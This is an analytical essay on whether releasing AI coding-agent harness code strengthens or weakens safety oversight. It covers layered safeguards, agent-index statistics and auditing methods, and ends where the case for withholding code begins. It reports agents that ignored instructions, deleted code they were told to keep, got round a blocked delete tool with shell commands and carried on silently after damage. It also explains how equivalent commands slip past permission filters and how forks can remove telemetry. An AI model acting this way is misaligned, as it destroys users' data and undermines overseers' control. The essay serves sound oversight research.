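# Does publishing the code of AI agents improve or weaken safety oversight?

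## What agent code is and what its release exposes

An AI agent is a language model together with software, called the harness, that turns some of the model's text output into actions on a computer, such as opening a file, running a command or sending a request over the network. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of 30 widely used products, counted a system as an agent only if it had write access to a computer and could reliably make at least three tool calls on its own from a high-level instruction. Coding agents such as OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI are the most familiar kind.

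"Agent code" here means the harness, which is separate from the model itself, a very large file of trained numbers called the weights. Developers disagree about whether to publish the harness. OpenAI develops the command-line version of Codex in the open, while xAI ships its agent, Grok Build, as a closed program. Publication lets outsiders both read an agent's safeguards and remove them. Which matters more depends a good deal on where the safeguards are.

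### The loop

The harness begins by assembling a long text from the developer's standing instructions, a description of each available tool, and the user's request. It sends this text to the model, which returns either an answer for the user or a tool call, a short structured message containing a tool's name and arguments. The harness checks the call, runs it, adds the output to the text and sends everything back. The cycle repeats until the model returns an answer with no tool call. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) reports that one session can run to hundreds of rounds. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains OpenAI's version of the cycle and refers readers to the public repository for finer detail, an option that a closed product does not offer.

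The model never touches the disk. It emits a string of text, and the harness either executes that string or doesn't.

*Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) compared the source code of eleven coding agents. It found that the harness of the research tool mini-SWE-agent covers every basic function in roughly 100 lines, whereas Codex's runs to about 1.1 million. Most of the extra code in the commercial products handles safety, the user interface, extensions and connections to other software, rather than the tasks themselves. Publishing a commercial harness therefore largely exposes this supporting code, including the safeguards.

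### One deletion, layer by layer

Suppose a user starts an agent from a terminal in a folder of video projects and tells it that the disk is nearly full. The model calls for a list of folder sizes. The list shows 60 gigabytes in `exports`, which holds the only finished copies of two years' work but looks like output that a program could regenerate. The model then returns a second call, `rm -rf exports`, which deletes the folder and everything in it without asking for confirmation.

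This user is hypothetical, but such accidents turn up often. Zhong and colleagues gathered 290 public reports of agents misusing files, dating from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 207 involved confirmed harm or a demonstrated attack, and deletion accounted for 39 per cent of the operations behind them. (Nobody files a report about an uneventful clean-up, so the figure describes the mix of harms and gives no idea of how often agents cause them.)

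The first possible safeguard for the folder is the model, whose training may make it likely to return a question, such as whether the exports have a backup, before it returns a command. A closed model does this on the provider's servers. But this is only a tendency, and no code guarantees it. In one of the reports, a user told an agent to delete only the files it had created, and the agent deleted all the project's code.

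The system prompt is the standing text that the harness places ahead of every conversation. Many harnesses add a file of instructions from the user's own project. Either text could contain the sentence "ask before deleting anything". The harness assembles the text on the client (the user's machine), but nothing there enforces that sentence, which is only a request to the model. Zhong and colleagues found instructions that the model did not follow in 56 of the 290 reports. Sometimes the agent had acknowledged the instruction and then ignored it. In other cases the harness had dropped the instruction from the model's working text while compressing a long session, so a better model would not have helped. Soldani (2026), in *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, likewise describes instructions as advisory, whereas permission rules, sandboxes and isolation of the whole machine constrain what can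 happen.

Tool definitions list the tools the model can call. The harness, which is code on the client, runs only the tools it implements, so an agent whose only tool reads files cannot delete a folder, whatever the model outputs. This control is coarse because coding agents need a shell, the general command line, to run tests and builds, and a shell can delete anything the user can delete. Zhong and colleagues traced 77 reports to the gap left by shell access, including some in which the harness blocked its own delete tool and the agent used `rm` instead.

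Permission checks come next. The harness compares the command with a set of rules and then runs it, refuses it or shows it to the user for approval. In Claude Code, as Soldani explains, refusals take priority over everything else, so a rule against `rm *` would stop the deletion even if another rule approved it. Without such a rule, the result depends on the mode:

- In Manual mode the user sees the command and can decline it.
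- In Accept Edits mode the program approves `rm` inside the working folder by itself, and `exports` is gone.
- In auto mode, which recent versions use by default for interactive sessions, a second model reviews the action in place of the user and blocks it if it judges the action unsafe.

All of this code runs on the client, but the reviewing model, like the main one, runs on a server. Codex has a similar arrangement, in which OpenAI says a separate agent grades requests to act outside the sandbox.

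Rules that match the text of a command have a well-known weakness, which is that other commands can have the same effect. If a rule blocks `rm`, an agent can still delete the file with `unlink`, `find -delete` or a line of Python. Filters that missed a command's real effect contributed to 52 of the reports. Auto-approval by the user figured in 80 reports. Zhong and colleagues attribute this largely to fatigue, since users who don't auto-approve can face hundreds of prompts in a session.

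A sandbox is a boundary that the operating system enforces. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex running locally has no network access by default, and its file access typically stops at the edge of the current workspace. If the user had started the agent in a neighbouring folder, the sandbox would have blocked the deletion, whatever the model had output. But `exports` lies inside the workspace, where the agent is supposed to be able to change things. The approval setting wouldn't necessarily help either. OpenAI explains that under the `on-request` policy, Codex works freely within the sandbox and asks only when it needs to go further, so catching this command would take a separate rule about the command itself. Codex does keep a few paths inside the workspace read-only, including the folder where the version-control system Git stores a project's history. That protects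 files saved in Git, but few people keep 60 gigabytes of video there.

The sandbox is the strongest client-side safeguard, but the harness has to turn it on. Zhong and colleagues compared six agents and found that the sandbox is optional in Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Microsoft's VS Code Copilot, and missing from the open-source OpenCode. Codex and the code editor Cursor turn it on by default, but when a command fails inside the sandbox, they offer to run it again outside.

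Logging cannot stop the deletion, but it affects whether anyone finds out in time to act. In 68 per cent of the reports that record how the agent reacted, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. The harness keeps a transcript on the client, and Claude Code also saves checkpoints from which a user can restore earlier versions of files. Soldani notes that the checkpoints do not track files changed only by shell commands, so they would probably not restore `exports`. Telemetry is usage data that the software sends to its developer. An organisation can also collect such records for itself, as OpenAI does to explain the behaviour of the coding agents its staff use. Code produces these records reliably enough, but a person or another program still has to read them.

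The last part of the system is the provider's own servers, which run the model and which users cannot edit. A provider can run a misuse classifier there, a program that screens conversations for forbidden uses, and it can suspend accounts. Neither would have done much for the owner of `exports`, because the request was innocent and programmers type the same command every day. OpenAI also offers Codex as a cloud service, which runs the agent in containers on OpenAI's machines, with no access to the user's system. An agent running there could not have deleted the folder, but it also could not have freed any space on the user's disk.

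Nearly every safeguard that could have forcibly protected the folder runs on the client, in the harness. Client-side safeguards mostly protect users from their own agent, while server-side ones mostly protect other people from the user. Publishing a harness exposes the client-side safeguards and does not affect the servers. A closed client is already partly exposed, because its compiled code is on the user's disk. That code is hard to read, but the client has settings that turn off many of its protections.

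### Two decisions and four release states

The harness and the weights are separate, and a developer can publish either without the other. They exchange text through a narrow interface, so people can replace either one without changing the other. *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), an earlier catalogue of 67 agents, has separate entries for the availability of weights, data, code, scaffolding (another word for the harness) and documentation. Nearly all of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues examined run on models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families. Publishing the harness of a product built on such a closed model does not make the model any more open.

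Gemini CLI shows how separate an agent's harness and model can be. Google released the harness under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone reuse and modify the code, but kept the Gemini models closed. Alibaba used the code to build Qwen Code, a fork (a separately maintained copy) that works with its own Qwen models, some of which have open weights. Barbaste and colleagues report that in June 2026 Google ended the Gemini CLI service for consumers and moved them to a closed successor, Antigravity CLI, while enterprise customers kept access. Consumers still had the Gemini CLI code but could no longer use it with Google's service, while Qwen Code could keep running with another model.

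Most agents fall into one of the four combinations in the table below. The table treats the harness as one block because the system prompt, tool definitions, permission checks, sandbox settings and local logs all ship together. For the fourth combination, it assumes that the user runs the model on their own hardware.

| Release state | Layer | Who can read it | Who can change it | Who can monitor it | Who can switch it off |
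|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed (Grok Build, Antigravity CLI) | Harness | Developer | Developer; users only through settings | User on screen; developer through telemetry | User; developer by ending the service |
| | Model and servers | Provider | Provider | Provider | Provider |
| Code visible but not reusable | Harness | Anyone | Developer by right; others can alter a copy but have no licence to | User; developer through telemetry in official copies | User; developer by ending the service |
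| | Model and servers | Provider | Provider | Provider | Provider |
| Harness open, model closed (Codex CLI, Gemini CLI) | Harness | Anyone | Anyone, in their own copy | Whoever runs the copy; developer only if the telemetry stays in | Whoever runs the copy |
| | Model and servers | Provider | Provider | Provider, for every request | Provider, for one account or for all |
| Harness and weights both open (Qwen Code with open Qwen weights) | Harness | Anyone | Anyone, in their own copy | Whoever runs the copy | Whoever runs the copy |
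| | Model | Anyone who downloads it | Anyone who downloads it | Whoever runs it | Whoever runs it |

A program can enter the second state through its owner's choice of licence or by accident. Anthropic has not published the source of Claude Code, but a copy has circulated since the code was exposed in March 2026, and Barbaste and colleagues worked from that copy. A closed harness can also run an open-weight model, but anyone who wants to examine the harness's safeguards can see no more of them than in the fully closed state.

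The largest change in the table comes between the third state and the fourth. While the model is closed, every round of the loop passes through a provider's servers, even when the harness is a heavily altered copy, and the provider can refuse to answer. Once the weights are public, anyone with the hardware can run the model without the provider, and people can retrain it until its refusals disappear. "Read" also means less for weights than for code, because a file of weights contains billions of numbers and nothing that corresponds to a rule about a command, which a reader can find in the permission module of Codex.

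### What oversight consists of

Safety oversight is people's ability to inspect an agent's safeguards, monitor what it does, intervene, and hold someone accountable. Releasing the agent's code can strengthen one of these functions and weaken another, and it often benefits different people from those it harms.

The most obvious gain from publishing agent code is that people can inspect it. Because the code for Codex and OpenCode is public, Zhong and colleagues could report that Codex ships 120 default rules for shell commands in about 4,700 lines of code, and that OpenCode ships 10 rules in about 800. For Claude Code they gave an approximate figure of 150 rules and marked them "closed". A Codex user can check whether `rm -rf exports` matches a rule before running anything. A user of a closed harness has to rely on black-box tests, entering commands, preferably in a folder that contains nothing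 valuable, and watching what happens.

However, publishing the code can weaken monitoring. A developer with one official build receives telemetry from it and may notice, for example, that refused deletions have jumped since the last update. Anyone who forks the code can remove the telemetry, for privacy or for worse reasons, and the developer then receives no data from that copy. Users of the fork can still check exactly what data the program sends and to whom. If the fork still calls a closed model, the model's provider still sees the requests, including the commands the model proposes.

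Who can intervene depends on who controls the copy. A user can always kill the process. An employer can go further. In Claude Code, Soldani writes, an organisation can install managed settings on its machines that no user setting or command-line option overrides. Similarly, OpenAI's *Auto-review* allows Codex users to write their own policy for the reviewing agent, but an organisation's requirements come first. In both products the harness applies the organisation's settings, so they are guaranteed only in the official program, and someone who edits a copy can remove the code that reads them. Open code does, however, allow the user who has just lost `exports` to write a check against folder deletion that same afternoon and share it. The developer may write a better one the next day, but cannot push it into the forks, whose maintainers have to adopt it themselves.

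It is harder to decide who is answerable for an accident. Zhong and colleagues identified the model as a cause in 168 of their 290 reports, the harness in 218 and the user in 105, with many accidents having several causes. In the disk-space case, the model produced a bad command, a permission mode let it through, and the user may have picked that mode. Public code helps an outsider work out which rule allowed the command, whereas with a closed harness the developer holds most of that evidence. But if the harness was a fork, with a permission system from one company, edits by a volunteer and a model from a second company, the outsider could reconstruct the deletion step by step and still not know who is answerable to the user.

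## How many developers release their agents' code

Most companies keep their agents' code closed. The main counts come from the two editions of the AI Agent Index. At the end of 2024, 49 per cent of the systems in the first edition had published code, and at the end of 2025, 23 per cent of those in the second did. The two editions cover very different sets of agents, so the lower figure is not evidence that developers became less open.

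### The two counts

Casper and colleagues compiled the first edition between August 2024 and January 2025 from web searches, academic papers, benchmark leaderboards and existing lists of agents. They filled in a card with 33 fields for each of 67 systems and asked the developers for corrections (36 per cent replied). Developers had released code for 33 systems (49.3 per cent) and documentation for 47 (70.1 per cent). Public information about safety was much rarer. It included a safety policy for 13 systems (19.4 per cent), results from the developer's own safety evaluations for 5 (7.5 per cent), and results from external safety evaluations for 6 (9 per cent).

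Universities account for much of the released code. Of the 18 academic systems, 16 had published their code, compared with 17 of the 49 company systems, or about 35 per cent. The academic figure is high partly because of the entry rules. A system had to be either open source or a product in commercial or other consequential use, so an unsold research prototype was unlikely to qualify without published code.

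For the second edition, Staufer and colleagues covered fewer agents in more detail. They started with 95 candidates, kept 30 widely used products, and recorded 45 fields of information about each as of 31 December 2025. They classed 23 of the products as fully closed. The other seven had an open framework or harness:

- OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, which run in a terminal
- Alibaba's MobileAgent and ByteDance's Agent TARS, which operate graphical interfaces
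- Browser Use, n8n and WRITER, which the index groups with products for automating business work

Several companies have more than one product among the 30. OpenAI has five and Google has three, and each opened only its command-line coding agent. Of the 22 companies, 7 (32 per cent) had at least one open agent. This is probably the better measure of how many developers release code, although it counts OpenAI, which opened one product in five, the same as a company that opened all its products.

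A public page on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, does not reliably show whether an agent is open, so Staufer and colleagues checked openness separately. Claude Code had a GitHub repository with 50,700 stars (roughly, bookmarks from users) in 2025, but their entry for it reads "closed source".

The index relies only on public information, not on tests of the agents. A second annotator reviewed every entry, and the reviewers settled discrepancies in 37 of the 1,350 fields. The companies had four weeks to correct the drafts, but only 23 per cent responded, and just four of the 30 agents received substantive comments. These limits matter little for the count of open agents, since anyone can check whether a company has published its harness. They matter more for the safety fields, because a company may run many tests and publish none of them.

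### Why the figures don't show a decline

None of the 30 products in the second edition came from a university. Excluding academic systems from the first edition as well lowers its figure from 49 to 35 per cent, which removes more than half of the gap between the editions. The rest of the gap amounts to three or four agents. At the first edition's rate for companies, about ten of the 30 products would have been open, and seven were.

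The entry rules could easily account for a difference of that size. The second edition required an agent to have at least one sign of prominence, such as 10,000 searches, 20,000 GitHub stars or a developer worth at least $1 billion. The agent also had to be usable without software engineering expertise and able to handle general tasks. The last rule excluded agents built only for coding, though Claude Code and Codex qualified because they can do other work by writing code. In the first edition, 50 of the 67 systems specialised in software engineering or computer use.

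These rules removed both open-source and closed agents. The open-source coding agents Aider, Cline and OpenHands were among the 95 candidates but did not make the final 30, and neither did the closed agents Cursor, Devin and GitHub Copilot. It's hard to know whether the exclusions raised or lowered the percentage overall.

The rules also allowed products for automating business work, which the first edition had mostly left out. Casper and colleagues had excluded IBM's WatsonX because they judged it not meaningfully more agentic than an ordinary ChatGPT model of the time. A year later, Staufer and colleagues included watsonx Orchestrate and twelve other business products. Only three of the thirteen have an open harness.

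The definition of openness also changed. The first edition had separate fields for code and scaffolding, and its 49 per cent refers to the code field. The second edition combined the two, and its count of seven refers to agents with an open framework or harness. A company that had released some code but not the harness could have counted as open in the first edition and closed in the second. According to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details* page, only nine fields stayed the same between editions.

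Neither edition followed the same products from year to year, so the two figures can't show whether developers are becoming more secretive. The second edition's figure is more relevant to the agents that most people and businesses use. The first edition's figure gives a better idea of what is available to researchers, who can study an academic agent's code even if few people use the agent.

### Whether open agents disclose more about safety

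There is little sign in either edition that developers who publish their code are more willing to publish their safety tests. In the first edition, 33 systems had released code and only 13 had a public safety policy, so at least 20 of the systems with public code had no such policy. Universities released code far more consistently than companies did, but Casper and colleagues note that most of the systems with formal, publicly reported safety testing came from a few large companies, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

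The second edition has eight safety fields for each of the 30 agents, or 240 entries in total. Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of them, so the average agent had information in 3.5 fields. The average was 4.5 for chat products (which include the command-line agents), 3.2 for browser agents and 2.7 for business products.

The best-documented agent and the two worst-documented are all closed. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight fields, while Moonshot AI's Kimi and Manus each had information in only one. Codex, which is open, had information in six, according to its entry in the AI Agent Index. Codex and Claude Code do similar work, so comparing their entries gives some idea of what these scores measure.

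| Safety field | Codex (open harness) | Claude Code (closed) |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrails | Safety training of the model; monitoring and enforcement against misuse | Training to refuse malicious instructions; classifiers; permissions; confirmation of risky actions |
| Sandboxing | Operating-system sandbox, on by default | Operating-system sandbox, which the user turns on |
| Risks evaluated | Cyber attacks; destruction of data; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Misuse of agents |
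| Internal safety results | Codex addendum to a system card | Section of the system card for the model Opus 4.5 |
| Third-party testing | Tests of cyber capabilities by Irregular | Gray Swan benchmark for attacks on tool use |
| Benchmarks | System card and addendum | Opus 4.5 system card |
| Bug bounty or disclosure programme | None found | Yes |
| Known incidents | None found | Use in a cyber-espionage campaign |

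(A system card is a developer's report on the testing of a model or product.)

The two-point difference between Claude Code and Codex is less meaningful than it looks. Claude Code gets one of its eight points because an attacker used it for espionage, and Codex misses that point because the annotators found no incident to record. The scoring counts an absence of known incidents as missing information. Only eight of the 30 agents had a recorded incident, so this field accounts for 22 of the 135 gaps. The other point is for the bug bounty, a real advantage for Claude Code. However, several of Claude Code's entries rely on the system card for the model Opus 4.5, whereas Codex has an addendum about the agent itself.

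A full comparison would cover all eight fields for the seven open and 23 closed agents. Staufer and colleagues name the agents on both sides for only a few measures, and I have not guessed the rest.

| Recorded in the second edition | Open agents (7) | Closed agents (23) |
|---|---|---|
| System card specific to the agent | 1: Codex | 3: ChatGPT Agent, Claude Code, Gemini 2.5 Computer Use |
| Third-party testing | 1: Codex | 2: Claude, ChatGPT |
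| Runs autonomously with no documented stop option | 2: MobileAgent, n8n | 2: HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx |
| Known incident or reported security concern | 0 | 8, including ChatGPT, Claude Code and Perplexity Comet |

The two groups have system cards at similar rates, one in seven and roughly one in eight. The closed figure may be slightly too high because Gemini 2.5 Computer Use has no entry of its own among the 30. The figures for third-party testing are less reliable. Staufer and colleagues name three agents with such testing but also report that 23 of the 30 have no information about it, which leaves four agents unexplained. Claude Code is not one of the three, even though its entry lists an outside test.

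The favorable incident figures for open agents are weak evidence that those agents are safer. An incident is recorded only if somebody notices and reports it, and products as popular as ChatGPT attract far more users, attackers and journalists than MobileAgent does.

Open agents appear to have poor stop options, but the annotators read only their documentation and readme files, not their code. MobileAgent or n8n could have a working stop function, sandbox or permission check that its documentation doesn't mention. An open agent therefore gets no credit in the index for safeguards that are visible only in its source code, even though letting anyone read that code is the main kind of transparency that publishing a harness offers.

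Published code does not replace the missing reports. A reader can work out from a permission check's source code which commands it blocks, but not how often the agent got around it in the developer's tests, or whether the developer ran any. Even among the 13 agents that the AI Agent Index counts as having frontier levels of autonomy, developers disclosed safety evaluations of agentic behaviour for only four.

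Who develops an agent seems to be a better guide to its safety disclosure than whether its code is open. Staufer and colleagues found the most extensive reporting at OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft, two of which have an open agent. Similarly, neither Browser Use, which is open, nor Perplexity's Comet, which is closed, gave users a way to step in while a task was running. With only seven open agents, though, one or two different entries could change any of these comparisons.

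### Changes since the second edition

In June 2026, the website that Casper and colleagues launched with the first edition still presented the 2025 edition as current. Several prominent agents have changed since that edition's cut-off date or appeared after it.

Gemini CLI is the hardest to classify because Google has moved its consumer users to a closed successor but left the code public. Amplifying's *Gemini CLI* page lists the project as active and open source, and it would presumably still count as open if the index's method were applied again.

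DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company not in the second edition, seems to have moved towards openness. The newsletter writer rickhigh reports that the company has published DeepSeek Harness under the MIT License, which allows almost any reuse. Users can replace every layer of the program, including the model, the tools, the sandbox and the agent loop. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that drew wide attention in early 2026, also came too late to be counted. Claude Code would still count as closed, even though its source was exposed in March 2026.

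Even an updated edition covering 30 products would include only a small part of the field, since Amplifying's tracker ranks 40 command-line agents alone. Nobody has established what share of all agents in use has open code.

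## The case for publishing agent code

The main safety argument for publishing a harness is that outsiders can check its safeguards without having to trust the developer. This argument is strong for permission checks and sandboxes, which are ordinary code. It is much weaker for the model's behaviour, and it doesn't apply to the provider's servers at all. When developers explain why they publish their code, they mention inspection but write mostly about attracting users and helping other companies build products.

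### The reasons publishers give

Google used the inspection argument when it released Gemini CLI. In the company's announcement, *Gemini CLI*, Mullen and Salva (2025) wrote that developers can read the code to see how it works and "verify its security implications". They also expected outsiders to report bugs and improve the program's security practices. Salva told VentureBeat that users have "complete transparency" into the tool and that it can reach only the information they explicitly provide. Anyone can compare his claim about access with the code.

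Much of the announcement, though, is a sales pitch. Anyone with a personal Google account could make 60 model requests a minute and 1,000 a day for free, and could pay to run several agents at once. Google loses little by giving away the harness if doing so brings developers to a model that only Google can supply. Google later decided to move consumers to a closed successor, which is consistent with a commercial motive.

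In its early readme for Codex CLI, OpenAI gave only one reason for making the program open source, "so you can see and contribute to how it develops". Its later explanation is mostly about products. In *Codex as a platform*, Bonamy and Choi (2026) told developers that they could inspect the layer between their application and the model, understand how it behaves and adapt it. Their examples include Cisco, which uses Codex in a tool for building apps, and a tax-preparation pilot that processed 7,000 returns and cut preparation time by about a third. They don't mention outside safety review. The newsletter writer rickhigh also reads the release as an invitation to bet on OpenAI's product. He or she reports that SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) has now published the source of Grok Build, which had been closed.

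An auditor can inspect a permission check just as easily whether Google published it for safety or to sell model access. But the motive affects which parts of the code a company opens and for how long, so oversight that relies on published code depends on a business decision that could change.

*AI Agents Are Here. What Now?* (2025), from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and software, gives more direct safety reasons. It argues that open development lets the community verify how agents behave and makes it harder for any one organisation to sacrifice privacy or truthfulness for profit. It also presents open source as a counterweight to a few powerful companies controlling agent development, and as a way for the community to set its own safety standards. Hugging Face has a commercial interest in openness too, but its researchers don't support every kind of open agent. A month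 later, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argued in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* that risks to people increase as users hand over more control, and that nobody should build agents that can run their own code beyond predefined limits.

The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, also argues that shared agent software should be governed neutrally, outside any one company. It set up the Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025 for this purpose. The first projects were goose, a harness from the payments company Block; the Model Context Protocol, Anthropic's standard for connecting agents to tools; and AGENTS.md, OpenAI's format for project instructions. The last two are shared standards, which do not necessarily let anyone read an agent's permission checks, since Anthropic could give away its protocol and still keep Claude Code closed.

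### The argument from verifiability

The safety reasons combine into an argument with four steps:

1. A safeguard that depends on secrecy fails once attackers learn how it works.
2. Developers have reasons to overstate their safeguards.
3. Outsiders can verify a claim about a safeguard only if they can see what enforces it.
4. Publishing the code therefore makes oversight independent of the developer's word.

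The argument starts with a principle from cryptography. In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher system should remain secure even if the enemy obtains a full description of it. Under this requirement, now known as Kerckhoffs's principle, only the key, which users can easily change, has to stay secret.

A good sandbox meets this standard. Bolin, who leads OpenAI's open-source work on Codex, told Turing Post that the agent uses Apple's Seatbelt on macOS, and Bubblewrap, seccomp and Landlock on Linux. OpenAI wrote its own sandbox for Windows and published the code. Someone who knows all this still can't write outside the permitted folders unless they find a flaw. A list of forbidden commands doesn't meet the standard, because anyone who has read it can pick an equivalent command that it omits.

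Under Kerckhoffs's principle, designers should assume that the enemy knows the system, but they don't have to publish it. A company could build a sandbox that would stay secure if its code were published and still keep the code closed, so the case for publishing has to rest on the other steps in the argument.

How developers talk about their products offers some evidence for the second step. Ed Bayes, a product designer on Codex, told Software Engineering Daily (2026) that the agent's sandboxing and safety features are part of why someone might choose it over others. He also acknowledged that constantly asking users to approve commands creates tension. A company in this position has reason both to advertise strict safeguards and to make them less intrusive. This explains why a customer might want more than the company's assurance, though it doesn't show that OpenAI has overstated anything.

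The third step is slightly too strong as stated, because an outsider can disprove some claims without the code. For example, one deletion without asking disproves the claim that an agent always asks before deleting files. But black-box tests cannot establish that the claim holds in every case.

Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors limited to black-box tests cannot study a system's components separately, may get misleading results, and learn little about how to fix the failures they find. They considered two deeper kinds of access. White-box access lets auditors examine a model's weights and internal calculations, while "outside-the-box" access gives them material such as code, documentation and details of deployment. Harness code falls mostly under the second kind, so their conclusion supports letting auditors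 see it, but they also discussed ways to provide such access securely without releasing anything to the public. Publication goes further because it lets people check the code even if the developer would never have chosen them as auditors.

Outsiders began reading agents' code as soon as developers released it. When OpenAI launched Codex CLI in April 2025, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quoted from its system prompt, in which OpenAI tells the model that it works in a sandboxed folder and can log telemetry so that people can replay or inspect sessions later. The prompt doesn't enforce any of this, but the rest of the harness is public too, so a reader can check whether the code sets up the sandbox and writes the logs as described.

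### Checking whether an agent asks before deleting

Suppose a developer claims that its agent always asks before deleting a file. An auditor without access to the code runs 300 independent trials that each lead the agent to delete something, and the agent asks first every time.

An agent that asks before every deletion in 300 trials may well have a failure rate of zero, but the trials can't show that. If it failed to ask in 1 per cent of such cases, the probability of 300 trials without a failure would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. The test therefore gives an upper bound of about 1 per cent on the failure rate, at 95 per cent confidence. At that rate, an agent that made 20 deletions a day would fail to ask about once every five days. The upper bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials, so lowering it to 0.1 per cent would take about 3,000 trials without a failure.

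The bound also covers only the kinds of situation the auditor sampled. If every trial used `rm` in a small test folder at the start of a session, the result is weak evidence of how the agent would use `find -delete`, or how it would behave hours into a session. Mitchell and colleagues point out that the outputs of many agents vary even across similar situations, so an auditor can't assume that one trial represents all similar cases.

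With the code, the auditor can check whether any path from the model's output to a deletion avoids the permission check. Willison, for example, listed eleven tools that Gemini CLI gives the model, most of which he found by having the agent inspect its own code. None of the eleven is a delete tool, so the obvious path to a deletion is through `shell`, which executes commands. The auditor would also want to look at `write-file`, since replacing a file's contents with nothing does much the same damage as deleting it.

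The next step is to find out when `shell` requires confirmation. VentureBeat reported that Gemini CLI requires it for each command and offers the choices "allow once", "always allow" and deny. "Always allow" is already an exception to "always asks". The code would show how broad that exception is, for example whether approving one `rm` command covers only that exact command or every later command that starts with `rm`. An auditor who chose "allow once" in all 300 trials would not have tested this.

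Mullen and Salva also advertise that users can run Gemini CLI from scripts, without an interactive session. There may then be no one to approve a command, so the harness has to either refuse it or run it without asking. An auditor can read the code to see which it does.

If the auditor finds a path that skips the check, the claim is false and no further trials are needed. If every path goes through the check, the auditor has shown something that no number of trials could, because the result also covers commands the model has never produced. This still depends on the auditor having read the code correctly and on the operating system working as expected. The check also doesn't cover everything an approved command might do. A user might approve a command that runs the project's tests, and one of those tests might delete files. The auditor can therefore confirm only that the harness prompts the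 user before running any command the user hasn't already approved, which is a narrower claim than the developer's original one.

Reading a commercial harness is a lot of work. Codex's default command rules are only a tiny part of its code, and an auditor also has to check that no other code runs commands without applying them. Searching for the functions that start other programs considerably reduces how much code the auditor has to read.

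The code also makes testing more efficient. An auditor can replace the model with a short script that outputs any chosen tool call, then test a deletion command on every path in the permission check. A command that the real model might produce once in 10,000 sessions takes seconds to test this way. Some closed clients allow a similar test if the auditor can redirect their requests to another server, but without the code the auditor will find it hard to know which paths exist.

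### What the code can't reveal about the model

One objection is that the harness determines what an agent can do, while the model determines what it tries to do. Bolin himself drew this distinction when he told Turing Post that the harness handles security, such as which folders a command can read or write, whereas what most people in the industry call safety happens mainly on the backend, where the model decides which tool calls are appropriate. He described the harness as "following orders in a certain sense". Someone who forks Codex and keeps using OpenAI's models still gets the models' safety training. With another company's model, he said, safety is "a little more up in the air".

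How much this objection matters depends on how the agent works. Mitchell and colleagues rank agents by how much control the model has. In a simple system that chooses between functions written by the developer, the code contains every action the agent can take. At the top of their scale, the model writes and runs new code, so a list of functions reveals very little. Coding agents are close to the top. Bolin explained that Codex has no dedicated tool for reading files because OpenAI prefers to give the model a terminal and let it choose its own commands.

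But even for Codex, the published code shows what limits those commands run under. Mitchell and colleagues reserve the term "fully autonomous" for systems that can write and run code beyond predefined constraints, and an auditor can look for such constraints in the harness. An auditor can tell from the code whether an agent is able to delete files outside the current folder, but not how often it will try.

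That second question requires testing the model and harness together. Publication helps here too, because the harness can greatly affect the results. Bonamy and Choi report that keeping the model's earlier reasoning and compressing long sessions raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. A test of the same model in a poorer harness could therefore badly underestimate what the agent can do. Outsiders who have the harness can repeat a developer's test under the same conditions, if they also have access to the model.

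The objection may become more important over time. Bolin expects companies to correct agents more through model training and to rely less on the harness or on a person approving each step. He still considers the sandbox an important backstop, but if this shift happens, a published harness will contain a shrinking share of the safeguards that matter.

### Whether the published code is the code that runs

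The other objection is that a developer could publish one version of a program and run another, even without intending to deceive. OpenAI lists Codex CLI and its software development kit (a package that other programs use to run Codex) as open source, but not its extension for code editors or the web version of Codex. Chen (2026), in *Unlocking the Codex harness*, explains that all these products use the same harness, so the public code should be a good guide to the closed ones. But outsiders have to take OpenAI's word for that, and they can't read the closed code around the harness. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads engineering on Codex, also told Software Engineering Daily that the web version runs in an isolated virtual machine. That may well be true, but outsiders can't confirm it by reading the command-line program.

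When a program runs on the user's own machine, the user can simply download the published source, compile it and run the result. Most people install a ready-made program instead, and two techniques can help them find out where it came from.

In a signed release, the developer signs the finished file with a private key, and the user's computer checks the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature proves that the file hasn't changed since the holder of the private key signed it, but not that it was built from the published source, because the developer could also sign a file built from different code.

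A reproducible build fills that gap. The developer publishes the source along with the exact tools and settings used to compile it, and removes anything that would make the output vary, such as the time of compilation. Anyone who follows the same steps should get a file that is bit-for-bit identical to the official one. If the files match, the official program corresponds to the published source, so an audit of the source applies to the program people install. The main remaining doubt is the compiler, since a compromised one could insert the same hidden code into everyone's copy. A mismatch is harder to interpret, because it may come from a harmless difference in settings.

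The attack on XZ Utils, a widely used compression tool, shows why it matters whether a release matches its public code. In 2024 an engineer discovered that a maintainer had hidden a backdoor in two releases. The maintainer had signed the release packages, so their signatures were valid. But the packages included a malicious build script that was missing from the public repository, where most people would have read the code. Comparing a program built from the repository with one built from the release package could have revealed a difference, while rebuilding from the package alone would have reproduced the backdoor.

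Neither technique proves that the code is safe, since a reproducible build still contains any bugs in the source code. The techniques also don't cover settings that a program downloads after it starts, which could change its behaviour without changing the installed file. Users can partly address this by monitoring the program as it runs. VentureBeat notes that Gemini CLI users can route the tool's network traffic through a proxy and inspect it, which could reveal data leaving the machine that the published code doesn't account for.

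Users have no installed file to compare with the published code for the parts of an agent that run on the provider's servers. The provider can replace the model or change a misuse classifier without altering the public repository. After such a change, an audit of the sandbox would still hold, but tests of how often the agent tries to delete things would have to be repeated.

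## The case for withholding agent code

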